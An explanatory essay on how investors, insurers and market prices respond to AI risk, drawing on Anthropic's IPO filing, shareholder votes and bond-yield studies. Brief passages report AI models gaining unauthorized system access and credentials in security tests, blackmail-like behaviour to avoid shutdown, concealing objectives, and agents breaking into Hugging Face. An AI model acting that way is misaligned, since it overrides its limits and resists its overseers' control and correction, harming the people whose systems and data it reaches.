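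Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. In it, the company told investors that people inside and outside it had raised the concern that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But Meta went public in 2012, when it was called Facebook, and the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words though it doesn't claim to endanger humanity. The length is therefore weaker evidence of candor than the comparison with Meta suggests.

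SpaceX is a better comparison, because it also builds frontier models. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages in Anthropic's filing (28%) and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (about 15%). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* says SpaceX warned of a backlash against exploitative images made by its Grok model, but apparently not of public opposition to AI itself. SpaceX also launches rockets, so the two companies don't face the same risks, but the contrast suggests that companies have some freedom in how much they tell investors about the dangers of AI.

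What Anthropic warned about is more revealing when set beside what had already happened.

| Anthropic's warning | What had already happened |
|---|---|
| Models could take harmful actions without human involvement | Four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests |
| Its safeguards could fail | People had already got around some of them |
| Its insurance could fall short | Insurance hadn't fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement |
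| An incident at any AI company could hurt the whole industry | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Its views on AI safety could provoke a political backlash | Influential politicians had criticized it |
| Advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence | Nothing comparable |

In one incident, according to Mills, a model found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, sometimes in an attempt to avoid being shut down.

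Anthropic's models are also getting better at concealing their objectives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company expects this could make the models' alignment harder to measure. The admission is serious because investors depend on Anthropic's own measurements for almost everything they know about the safety of its models.

A filing can also give investors new information. On November 2, a week after filing the first version, Anthropic amended its S-1. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new passage in it on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting the threshold would trigger extra safety rules, so the disclosure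 could reasonably interest investors, as well as anyone who worries about AI improving itself faster than people can check it.

### Harm from rivals and from politicians

Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier AI company could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" for the whole industry. Anthropic could therefore suffer for another company's mistake even if it did everything right. The nuclear industry provides a good precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, federal regulators stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, including reactors whose owners had nothing to do with the accident.

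This gives shareholders in a careful company a financial reason to support safety rules for its competitors. If OpenAI's next accident would cost Anthropic's shareholders money, a law that makes OpenAI test its models protects them too. They have less reason to support the law if they expect little damage, and an accident at a rival might also send that rival's customers to Anthropic.

The political warning is more unusual, because Anthropic could reduce the risk by keeping quiet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company said its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff. The company mentioned its open disputes with Washington but didn't name Trump. It also told investors that it expects to keep supporting political groups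 and speaking about AI policy.

Most companies that thought their opinions might cost them government contracts would stop expressing those opinions. Anthropic's shareholders can't say nobody told them.

### Candid, or playing it down?

Mills calls Anthropic's SEC filing "an unusually candid warning", and it is, compared with other companies' filings. Few businesses tell prospective shareholders that their product might threaten humanity, or that people have circumvented their safeguards, which "are incomplete" (quoted in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, ABC News, 2026).

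Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reads the same document the opposite way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for its big mission but also wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible, so it downplays both the danger and how much it would give up to avoid it.

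By writing that "concerns have been raised", Anthropic reports what people have said without saying whether they're right. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger's estimate was also above 10%. A reader who saw only the word "could" might think the company meant something like one in a million.

Both readings seem partly right because they compare the filing with different things. It is frank for a share prospectus but mild given what Anthropic's leaders say they believe. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every danger, but not to explain which ones their executives take most seriously, which partly explains both the frankness and the mildness.

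Anthropic also warned that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Disclosing both risks is sensible legal drafting, because shareholders have been warned whether Anthropic releases a model too early and it does harm or holds one back and loses customers. But the disclosure doesn't help anyone predict which of the two the company will do.

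The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's prospectus presents harm to other people only as a possible cost to the company. Anthropic presents even its own honesty this way, warning that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti, who has compiled a register of 103 AI risks, notes that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow.

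This criticism applies more to securities law than to Anthropic, because a prospectus exists to tell investors what could happen to their money. Chakravorti suggests a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering the risks to everyone else. Anthropic would be a natural company to try it because it is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects.

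The extinction warning didn't deter investors. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had expected. Investors may have thought the warning was boilerplate, or believed it and bought anyway because no other investment would survive such a catastrophe either.

### Voting on AI

Shareholders who dislike how a company handles AI can try to change it by voting. Under SEC rules, someone who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can submit a proposal of up to 500 words for the annual meeting. Most proposals ask the board for a report or a new policy, and the board can ignore the result of the vote. But boards pay attention to proposals that get many votes, partly because the same shareholders elect them.

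Voting shares could matter more for catastrophic risk than selling them does. Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion spread across the whole market, with $100 million of it in AI developers. A safety measure would cut the developers' value by 2%, costing the fund $2 million. But it would also lower, by half a percentage point, the chance of a disaster that halves the value of everything the fund owns. That is worth $2.5 million (0.5% of $500 million), so the fund comes out $500,000 ahead. An investor who owned only AI developers would lose money from the same measure.

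Supporters of this "universal owner" argument think big diversified funds should vote to reduce dangers that any one company would ignore. The argument's weak point is its figure of half a percentage point, which is invented. Nobody can measure how far an audit reduces the chance of a disaster, and a fund manager who guesses wrong will have to explain the certain $2 million loss. Every rival fund also shares the benefit, whether or not it voted for the measure.

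Shareholder proposals on AI have been modest. The AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. The proposals won about 37% of the vote at Apple in February 2024 and 43% at Netflix that June, high figures for proposals that the board opposes. Unions were mainly worried about workers, including the actors and writers who had just been on strike.

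Conservative groups also file shareholder proposals on AI. One of them, the National Legal and Policy Center, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of how it obtains data to train AI, and the proposal won about 36% of the vote in December 2024. Apple's shareholders rejected a similar proposal in February 2025. In May 2025, Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders voted down a proposal for a committee of independent directors to oversee AI risks.

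These votes show that many investors, on both the left and the right, want to know what companies are doing with AI. The votes are poor evidence of demand for AI safety. The proposals dealt with jobs, data and board committees rather than testing models for dangerous abilities, so a fund could support all of them without having any view on the risk of human extinction.

It has since become easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In February 2025, SEC staff said that a proposal on a social issue could escape the usual exclusion for "ordinary business" only if the issue was significant to the particular company, not just to society. Companies that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked the staff whether they would object, but in November 2025 the staff stopped ruling on most of these disputes for the 2026 season. A company could then mostly rely on its own lawyers'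 opinion, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to go to court. Texas also passed a law in 2025 that lets companies based there require shareholders to hold $1 million or 3% of the shares to submit a proposal.

A change in the number of AI votes between 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what investors wanted. If fewer proposals reached a ballot, shareholders may have lost interest, companies may have excluded proposals, or the people who write them may have decided not to submit them. The proposals that did reach a ballot may also have been unusual.

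Even a very popular shareholder proposal would be hard to pass at some AI companies. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general voting power, so they could defeat a safety proposal that every other shareholder supported.

### What insurers won't cover

Insurers can force a company to take a risk seriously, which shareholders usually can't. If an insurer thinks a factory is a fire hazard, it can raise the premium, demand sprinklers or refuse to cover the building. In principle an insurer could do the same for AI, and demand testing before it covers a model.

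So far, many insurers have focused on excluding AI risk from their policies. Older liability policies often didn't mention AI, so they might have covered its mistakes even if insurers hadn't intended to. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any use of AI. AIG and Great American also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

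AI is a problem for insurers because it can go wrong for all their customers at once. An insurer might cover 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, costing $10 million, and will see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 companies instead use the same model, and all have their loss in the year that it fails, the average cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer would then pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century, which could bankrupt it.

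Real losses would fall somewhere between these two cases. The same problem makes insurers cautious about floods, which tend to hit a whole town. But insurers have long records of floods and almost none of failures by AI agents. So an insurer may exclude AI only because it can't work out a price, rather than because its experts expect a catastrophe.

Anthropic told investors that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover the harm. It also said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company had promised to cover some losses with no upper limit, and insurance for its directors was getting more expensive (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case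 AI disaster could be too big*).

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and power companies wouldn't build on those terms. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which had the government cover another $500 million and capped the industry's liability at the total. The law got reactors built, but it also meant that companies would not have to pay for the worst accidents, which insurance might have made them more careful to prevent. If AI companies can't get enough cover, they may well ask for something similar.

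A few insurers have started selling AI cover. Munich Re has insured against AI systems performing badly since 2018, and some newer firms will cover AI agents that pass their tests. This cover is promising for medium-sized harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. It can do little about extinction, because nobody would survive to make a claim. Insurance may help most with catastrophic risk indirectly, if the tests insurers require to prevent small accidents also catch some of the behavior that could lead to large ones.

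### What happened to ESG

Investors have taken up a cause before, under the label ESG ("environmental, social and governance"), which first appeared in a 2004 report backed by the United Nations. The idea was that investors should pay attention to issues such as pollution, the treatment of workers and the independence of boards, partly because these could affect returns. Fund managers turned the idea into products that sold extremely well for a few years.

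| Measure | At or near the peak | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Net flow of money for US sustainable funds (Morningstar) | $69 billion in, 2021 | $20 billion out, 2024 |
| S&P 500 companies that mentioned "ESG" on quarterly earnings calls (FactSet) | 156, late 2021 | 29, early 2024 |
| Environmental and social proposals that BlackRock supported | 47%, 2020–21 | 4%, 2023–24 |

ESG became a partisan issue. Texas passed a law in 2021 against doing state business with financial firms that boycotted fossil fuels. Florida announced in December 2022 that it would pull $2 billion from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. In June 2023 BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, who had done much to popularize ESG, said he had stopped using the term because people had weaponized it.

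American ESG funds lost investors partly because they performed badly in 2022. They tended to own few oil companies, and American energy shares rose by more than half that year while the S&P 500 fell by almost a fifth. Plenty of investors would have left even without Florida's opposition. European sustainable funds, which faced much less partisan hostility, continued to take in money in 2023 and 2024, though less than before. That suggests politics made the American decline worse, but doesn't show by how much.

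The fall in mentions also overstates the change. Some companies kept their environmental programs under the name "sustainability", much as Britain's AI institute kept testing for dangerous abilities after dropping "safety" from its name. American sustainable funds still held more than $300 billion at the end of 2024.

If AI safety followed the path of ESG, companies would discuss it often while it was popular, one party would turn against it, and the talk would decline faster than the practice. Some of that looks plausible. David Sacks used the phrase "Woke AI" to try to give AI safety the same label that hurt ESG, and the companies that added AI to their risk factors in 2024 could stop discussing it on earnings calls just as fast. Removing it from their filings would be harder, because a risk can be material whether or not the subject is popular.

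Unlike ESG investing, AI safety has never had an investment boom. An ESG fund could sell an oil company and buy a wind farm because the clean companies were mostly separate from the dirty ones. But Anthropic, the company best known for worrying about AI catastrophe, is also one of the companies most likely to build the system that causes it. A fund might have to buy Anthropic to reward caution, but would have to sell it to avoid the risk.

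ESG funds also had quantities they could measure, such as tons of carbon dioxide, but rating firms still disagreed widely about which companies were good. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of these firms and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Catastrophic risk from AI doesn't even have an accepted unit of measurement.

The politics also differ. Texas had an oil industry to protect, and its voters knew people who worked in it. AI safety has rich opponents, but Republican voters mostly want stricter rules for AI companies. A Republican treasurer who attacked a fund for demanding safer AI would therefore risk more with voters than Florida's officials did when they attacked BlackRock.

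## Whether market prices respond to AI risk

Market prices might be better evidence of what investors believe about AI risk than company filings or shareholder votes, because an investor who sells shares over a danger loses money if she is wrong. Companies can describe a danger in a filing, and shareholders can vote for a report on it, without betting money that the danger is real.

Prices can react to a risk very quickly. On the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, fell by about 12%, while shares in the other main contractors fell by only about 3%. An official commission took months to trace the explosion to a seal in Thiokol's boosters. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite this as a case where traders apparently worked out which company was responsible before anyone had published the answer.

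The Challenger disaster was easy for the stock market to price because one listed company was to blame and would have to pay fairly soon. Few AI risks meet those conditions.

### How to measure a reaction

An event study measures how far a price moved on some news beyond what the whole market explains. The part that the market doesn't explain is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

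A return here is the percentage change in price over a day. The number b is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a b of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. The number a is the share's typical return on a day when the market doesn't move, and it is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from ordinary days before the event, often using about a year of data.

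For example, Nvidia's shares fell 9% on November 5, 2026, while the S&P 500, used here to represent the market, fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Suppose that a is 0 and b is 1.7, which are invented but plausible values. Nvidia's expected fall is then 1.7 × 4.4%, or about 7.5%, which leaves an abnormal return of −1.5%. If Nvidia's abnormal return is often 2 points above or below zero on a quiet day, −1.5% is too small to mean anything, and the shares might have fallen 9% without any news about Nvidia in particular.

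The main problem is that several pieces of news often arrive on the same day. If a company reports bad earnings on the day a regulator fines it, the abnormal return reflects both, and the formula can't separate them. Researchers get around this by averaging over many events, since the unrelated news should differ each time, but that isn't possible with a single event.

News that traders expected is another problem, because the price will have moved already. An event study measures only the surprise.

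### The fall of November 5

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on November 5, two days after the midterms. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributed the fall to the Democrats' victory, which raised fears of more scrutiny of AI, and especially data centers. The table assumes a is zero and shows how large b would have to be for the market's fall to explain each company's entire fall.

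| Company | Fall on November 5 | b needed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| AMD (chips) | 17% | 3.9 |
| Nebius (rents out computing power for AI) | 15% | 3.4 |
| CoreWeave (rents out computing power for AI) | 10% | 2.3 |
| Nvidia (chips) | 9% | 2.0 |
| GE Vernova (power equipment) | 7.4% | 1.7 |
| Microsoft | 3.6% | 0.8 |
| Amazon and Alphabet | 2.2% each | 0.5 |

Hardly any large, established company has a beta (sensitivity to market moves) near 4, so the market's decline that day doesn't fully explain AMD's fall. Amazon and Alphabet did better than their betas would suggest.

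But the S&P 500 is a poor benchmark for that day, because companies tied to AI make up so much of it. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, reports that four of the index's 11 sectors rose, with makers of household staples gaining 1.5%. Subtracting the market's return therefore also removes part of the effect of the AI news that we want to measure.

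The choice of days matters even more. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% on November 4, so over November 4 and 5 together it fell only about 2.9%. Nvidia fell on both days, by about 12% in total. With the same invented b of 1.7, its abnormal return is about −7% over the two days, compared with −1.5% for November 5 alone. Someone who wanted to argue that the election hurt Nvidia, or that it didn't, could pick the window that supported their claim.

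Commentators gave three explanations for the fall.

One possible explanation for the crash is that investors expected slower data center construction after Democrats, who were generally tougher on data centers, won Congress and several governorships. The bank UBS estimated that possible construction pauses put around 30% of the data center capacity planned for 2028 at risk. The best evidence for this explanation comes from November 4, the day before the crash. The Dow, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3% that day, but two companies that depend on new data centers fell. The power company Vistra fell 14%, and Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment for data centers, fell 13%.

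**Financing.** Interest rates had climbed in late summer, which hurt companies that borrow heavily to build. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since October 6, mostly before anyone had voted. After the fall on November 5, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost a record of about $12.70 a year. The Nasdaq was already about 7% below its October peak when trading opened that morning.

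**Returns on AI spending.** Investors had been wondering for weeks whether the heavy spending on AI would ever pay off. If new doubts had caused the fall, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft should have dropped sharply, since they are among the biggest spenders. But they fell much less than the chipmakers, and some of the biggest technology companies had risen the day before. Gioino notes that some analysts thought political resistance could partly deflate an AI bubble without bursting it.

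There was other news too. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11% after weak earnings in the technology sector, and South Korea's main index dropped more than 5% overnight. The Korean drop followed the November 4 fall in data center shares in the US, so it wasn't really separate news.

Fear of slower construction probably explains most of what happened to the power and equipment companies on November 4. The 5.5% move on November 5 is much harder to split among causes because the explanations overlap. For example, a company with a half-built data center still has to pay interest while it waits for a permit, so a political delay quickly becomes a financing problem.

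Investors feared moratoriums and slow permits, so none of this is evidence that they were worried about AI safety. A law requiring developers to test frontier models would cost Nvidia very little by comparison, unless it also led developers to buy fewer chips.

### Incidents, regulation and broken encryption

The AI incidents of 2026 are hard to study this way because the companies involved often had no publicly traded shares. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A researcher could look at Microsoft instead, since it owns a large stake in OpenAI, but Microsoft earns most of its money elsewhere, so even serious harm to OpenAI might not stand out from the usual daily changes in Microsoft's share price.

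A listed company can lose a lot of value over a fairly minor failure. On February 26, 2024, the Monday after Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people, Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% while the S&P 500 fell 0.4%. If Alphabet's shares normally moved about one-for-one with the market, the abnormal return was −4%, or roughly $70 billion. Gemini's images had not hurt anyone. Investors may have worried that Google was falling behind in AI or that a political fight would cost it users, neither of which is a safety risk.

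The effect of regulation on market prices is hard to measure because traders can anticipate it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and it took effect in August 2024, so traders had years to read the drafts. The best date for an event study is probably Monday, December 11, 2023, the first trading day after negotiators reached a deal late on Friday night. Even then, a small reaction wouldn't show that the Act would cost companies little, since traders could have adjusted prices long before.

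Market reactions are easier to study when a rule arrives suddenly. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, with almost no warning, and the ban lasted about four weeks. The accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies and found that those with more to gain from generative AI had returns about 9% lower during the ban than those with less to gain. The effect is large for such a short ban, and the sample covers one small stock market for one month, so other news could explain some of it. Still, the result suggests that investors react when a rule takes away something companies were using.

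The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on Saturday, December 5 offer a stranger example. Stock exchanges were closed, but Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, trades around the clock. A Chinese report, ifeng's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), cites CoinDesk figures showing Bitcoin down about 25% for the week. It had fallen as low as $41,400, then recovered to $44,600 *after* the companies confirmed that the weaknesses were real.

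Bitcoin probably rose after the joint statement because traders had feared worse news and bought back in. After the National Security Agency's appeal for newer encryption that week, the investor Martin Shkreli had spread a claim that OpenAI could make ordinary computers as good as quantum computers at the relevant mathematics. OpenAI's researchers denied it, and the joint statement described a milder problem. An event study that ignored the earlier rumors could mistakenly conclude that flaws in encryption are good for Bitcoin.

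Borrowing made the fall steeper. When the price drops, exchanges automatically sell the holdings of traders who bet with borrowed money, which pushes the price down further. Exchanges closed more than $4.4 billion of these bets across all cryptocurrencies in 24 hours. Bitcoin had also been falling for months before the scare. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the total loss since early September at over 40%. Tangermann also writes that the joint statement seemed to do little to stop the losses, but the price he reports for December 7, about $46,500, is well above the low.

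Comparing Bitcoin with the cryptocurrency market doesn't help much. An index of 20 cryptocurrencies fell 22% that week, so with a b of 1, Bitcoin's abnormal return was only −3%. The other currencies rely on cryptography too, so subtracting their fall removes most of the reaction.

Still, this is probably the clearest case so far of prices reacting to a danger from frontier models. Bitcoin's owners knew exactly what they could lose. An analyst at Standard Chartered estimated that about 2 million bitcoins sit in wallets whose public keys are exposed, so a thief who worked out the matching private keys could take them. The bank cut its year-end forecast for bitcoin's price from $100,000 to $60,000.

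### What interest rates should do

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) suggests looking at the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation, to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy or cause human extinction.

Suppose Ruth expects AI to make her ten times richer by 2036. She has little reason to save today, when she is comparatively poor. If she expects AI to kill everyone by 2036, she has little reason to save either, since nobody will be around to spend the money. If enough people agreed with her on either point, they would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer lenders a higher real rate. A simple version of the relationship is

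r = ρ + δ + γg

where

- r is the real interest rate per year;
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending later;
- δ (delta) is the chance each year that humanity goes extinct;
- g is how fast people expect their spending to grow each year;
- γ (gamma) is how much people want to even out their spending between rich years and poor ones. When γ is 1, each extra point of growth adds a point to the rate, and when γ is 2 it adds two points.

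The table takes ρ as 1% and γ as 1.

| What people expect | ρ | δ | γg | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth of 2%, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| AI raises growth to 30% | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Normal growth, 5% chance of extinction each year | 1% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

Real rates have been far below 31%. At the end of 2022 the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. In their earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues estimated what that rate would be if investors believed a well-known set of forecasts, which gave transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) about a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. They assumed such AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. Their model gave a rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was never coming. With a 50%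 chance of transformative AI within five years, the model's rate was about 13 points higher than without it.

"AGI and the EMH" concluded in 2023, from low real interest rates, that either investors didn't expect transformative AI soon or investors were wrong. The 30-year real rate has risen since, to roughly 2.5% in 2025, but large government deficits alone could explain an increase of that size.

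Even a very high interest rate wouldn't show that investors feared AI, because expecting a boom would raise rates almost as much as expecting extinction. In the same model, increasing the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The method is therefore much better for forecasting when powerful AI will arrive than for judging how dangerous people think it is.

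The link between real interest rates and growth has decent support. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth. The link with extinction is harder to test, so they rely on studies of people who learned something about their own chances of dying. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see, but unlike extinction, one person's early death leaves the rest of the economy running normally.

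The formula also leaves out some reasons to save. People may save more as a precaution if they become less certain about their future income. Chow and colleagues give a version of the formula that accounts for this by subtracting ½γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, this lowers the rate by 2 points, which would cancel out the effect of a 2% yearly chance of extinction. People may also want to keep saving after becoming rich if AI invents things they badly want to buy.

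AI's effect on interest rates could depend most on how evenly people share the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero. People who own shares get rich, but people who depend on wages could lose out, and their demand for safe savings pushes rates down. In his earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise because people race to build up wealth before AI arrives, knowing that the rich will control more of the AI. Since reasonable assumptions can lead to either result, a low rate is only weak evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI.

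### What happened to bonds when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is closer to an event study. Andrews and Farboodi have since extended it to cover 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They looked at the yields, or yearly returns, on ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds.

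Yields fell after the release of new AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The formula predicts that yields would have risen if the models had made investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

To check whether the falls in yields could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, yields fell more than chance would usually produce, even after allowing for the many kinds of bond tested (p = 0.039). Over 30 days on either side, the falls weren't clearly bigger than chance would produce (p = 0.13).

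Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, moved their expected date for general AI earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, though 17 events is a small sample. One of them, the release of GPT-4, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Dropping any single date made little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

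The fall has several possible explanations. In the simplest model, with γ at 2, the average release lowered either the growth investors expected by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome (extinction, or so much abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the model multiplies growth by γ. It would be odd if impressive new models had made investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

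Andrews and Farboodi showed that changes in extinction risk can't fully explain how bond prices move around AI model releases. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same day. Human extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should change both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio changed for longer-term bonds around model releases, so something else must also have affected prices, perhaps lower expectations of inflation.

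Maresca's account of unequal gains would be consistent with the falling yields. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* introduces another explanation, from the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron. They think faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. If so, the cost of insuring American government debt should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

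The type of model may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), a follow-up to the study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This difference is hard to explain if investors were reacting only to how fast AI was advancing.

When the first version of the study appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question with a flat "No". Andrews and Farboodi now say their results suggest that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Both views are compatible with the same falling yields, because falling yields mean different things under the formula and its rivals. The study is decent evidence that news about AI moves the price of bonds not directly connected to AI, but it provides almost no information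 about how likely investors think a catastrophe is.

### Why extinction barely affects prices

A trader who was certain that AI would end humanity in ten years would struggle to profit from knowing it, because nobody could collect on a bet that paid out after extinction. She could bet that interest rates will rise by borrowing government bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But she would profit only if other investors came to agree with her while there was still time to enjoy the money, which wouldn't happen if the catastrophe came suddenly. Until they agreed, she would have to cover her losses.

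Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who warned of an AI takeover in November 2026, had said publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. Such a bet would have made money in 2022, because the 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points that year. But the likely causes were inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks raising rates, so the profit would not show that anyone else had started to worry about AI.

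Share prices are even less useful for measuring concern about AI risk, because shares gain so much if AI goes well. Suppose investors think a $100 share has a 10% chance of becoming worthless because everyone dies and a 90% chance of rising to $130 because AI goes well. The share is then worth about $117 (0.9 × $130), so its price rises by 17% even though investors see a 10% chance of extinction.

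Selling the share wouldn't protect anyone from that 10% either, because human extinction would leave no safer company to buy instead. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, by contrast, shares in companies based in cities that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit did worse than others, so investors could reduce their risk by owning companies elsewhere.

A good reply from Chow and colleagues is that believers could borrow and spend now. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be gone in a year, and someone will lend you $10 at no interest. You would expect to repay only $5 on average, since there is a 50% chance you'll be dead when the loan is due. It would make sense to keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100%. This works even if the catastrophe is sudden, because it doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds. You could also spend the money on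 AI safety research.

The reply works well for people who expect extinction almost immediately, but less well for the risks that most worried people believe in. If Ruth thinks the chance is 2% a year, then under the formula she should accept an interest rate 2 points higher than before. She might take out a slightly bigger mortgage, but she still shouldn't borrow on a credit card at 20%. There is also a 98% chance that the year ends normally and she still has to repay the loan, which could bankrupt her. Large investors can borrow much more cheaply, but their lenders still want collateral, and their clients might object to a plan to spend the fund.

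The lack of any visible extinction risk in market prices is some evidence that few wealthy investors expect extinction soon, because real interest rates would rise if a large group of them acted on that belief. It isn't good evidence about a risk of 1% or 2% a year, whose effect would be too small to distinguish from those of deficits, inflation and everything else that moves interest rates. Even if investors put the risk at zero, they could be wrong, since traders who are good at pricing chipmakers have no experience pricing extinction risk.

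### Which AI risks can move a price

A risk is most likely to move a market price when it would cause an identifiable company or asset to lose money within a few years, and when someone who bet on it would still be around to collect.

| Risk | Can it move prices? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ban or delay on data centers | Yes | Suppliers and builders lose income soon |
| A lawsuit or fine over an AI incident | Yes, if the company is listed | One company pays |
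| A lost government contract | Yes, if it is large for the company | One company loses the revenue |
| A flaw in encryption | Yes | Owners of the affected assets can lose them |
| Harm to the public that nobody has to pay for | Hardly | No company's earnings change |
| Human extinction | Hardly, except perhaps through interest rates | Every asset becomes worthless and nobody collects |

The law can move a risk from the bottom half of this table to the top. If AI developers had to pay heavily for near misses, such as a model that escaped a test but did little damage, investors would have a reason to care which companies had more of them. Share prices would then include the cost of some of the mistakes that might lead to extinction, though still not the cost of extinction itself.

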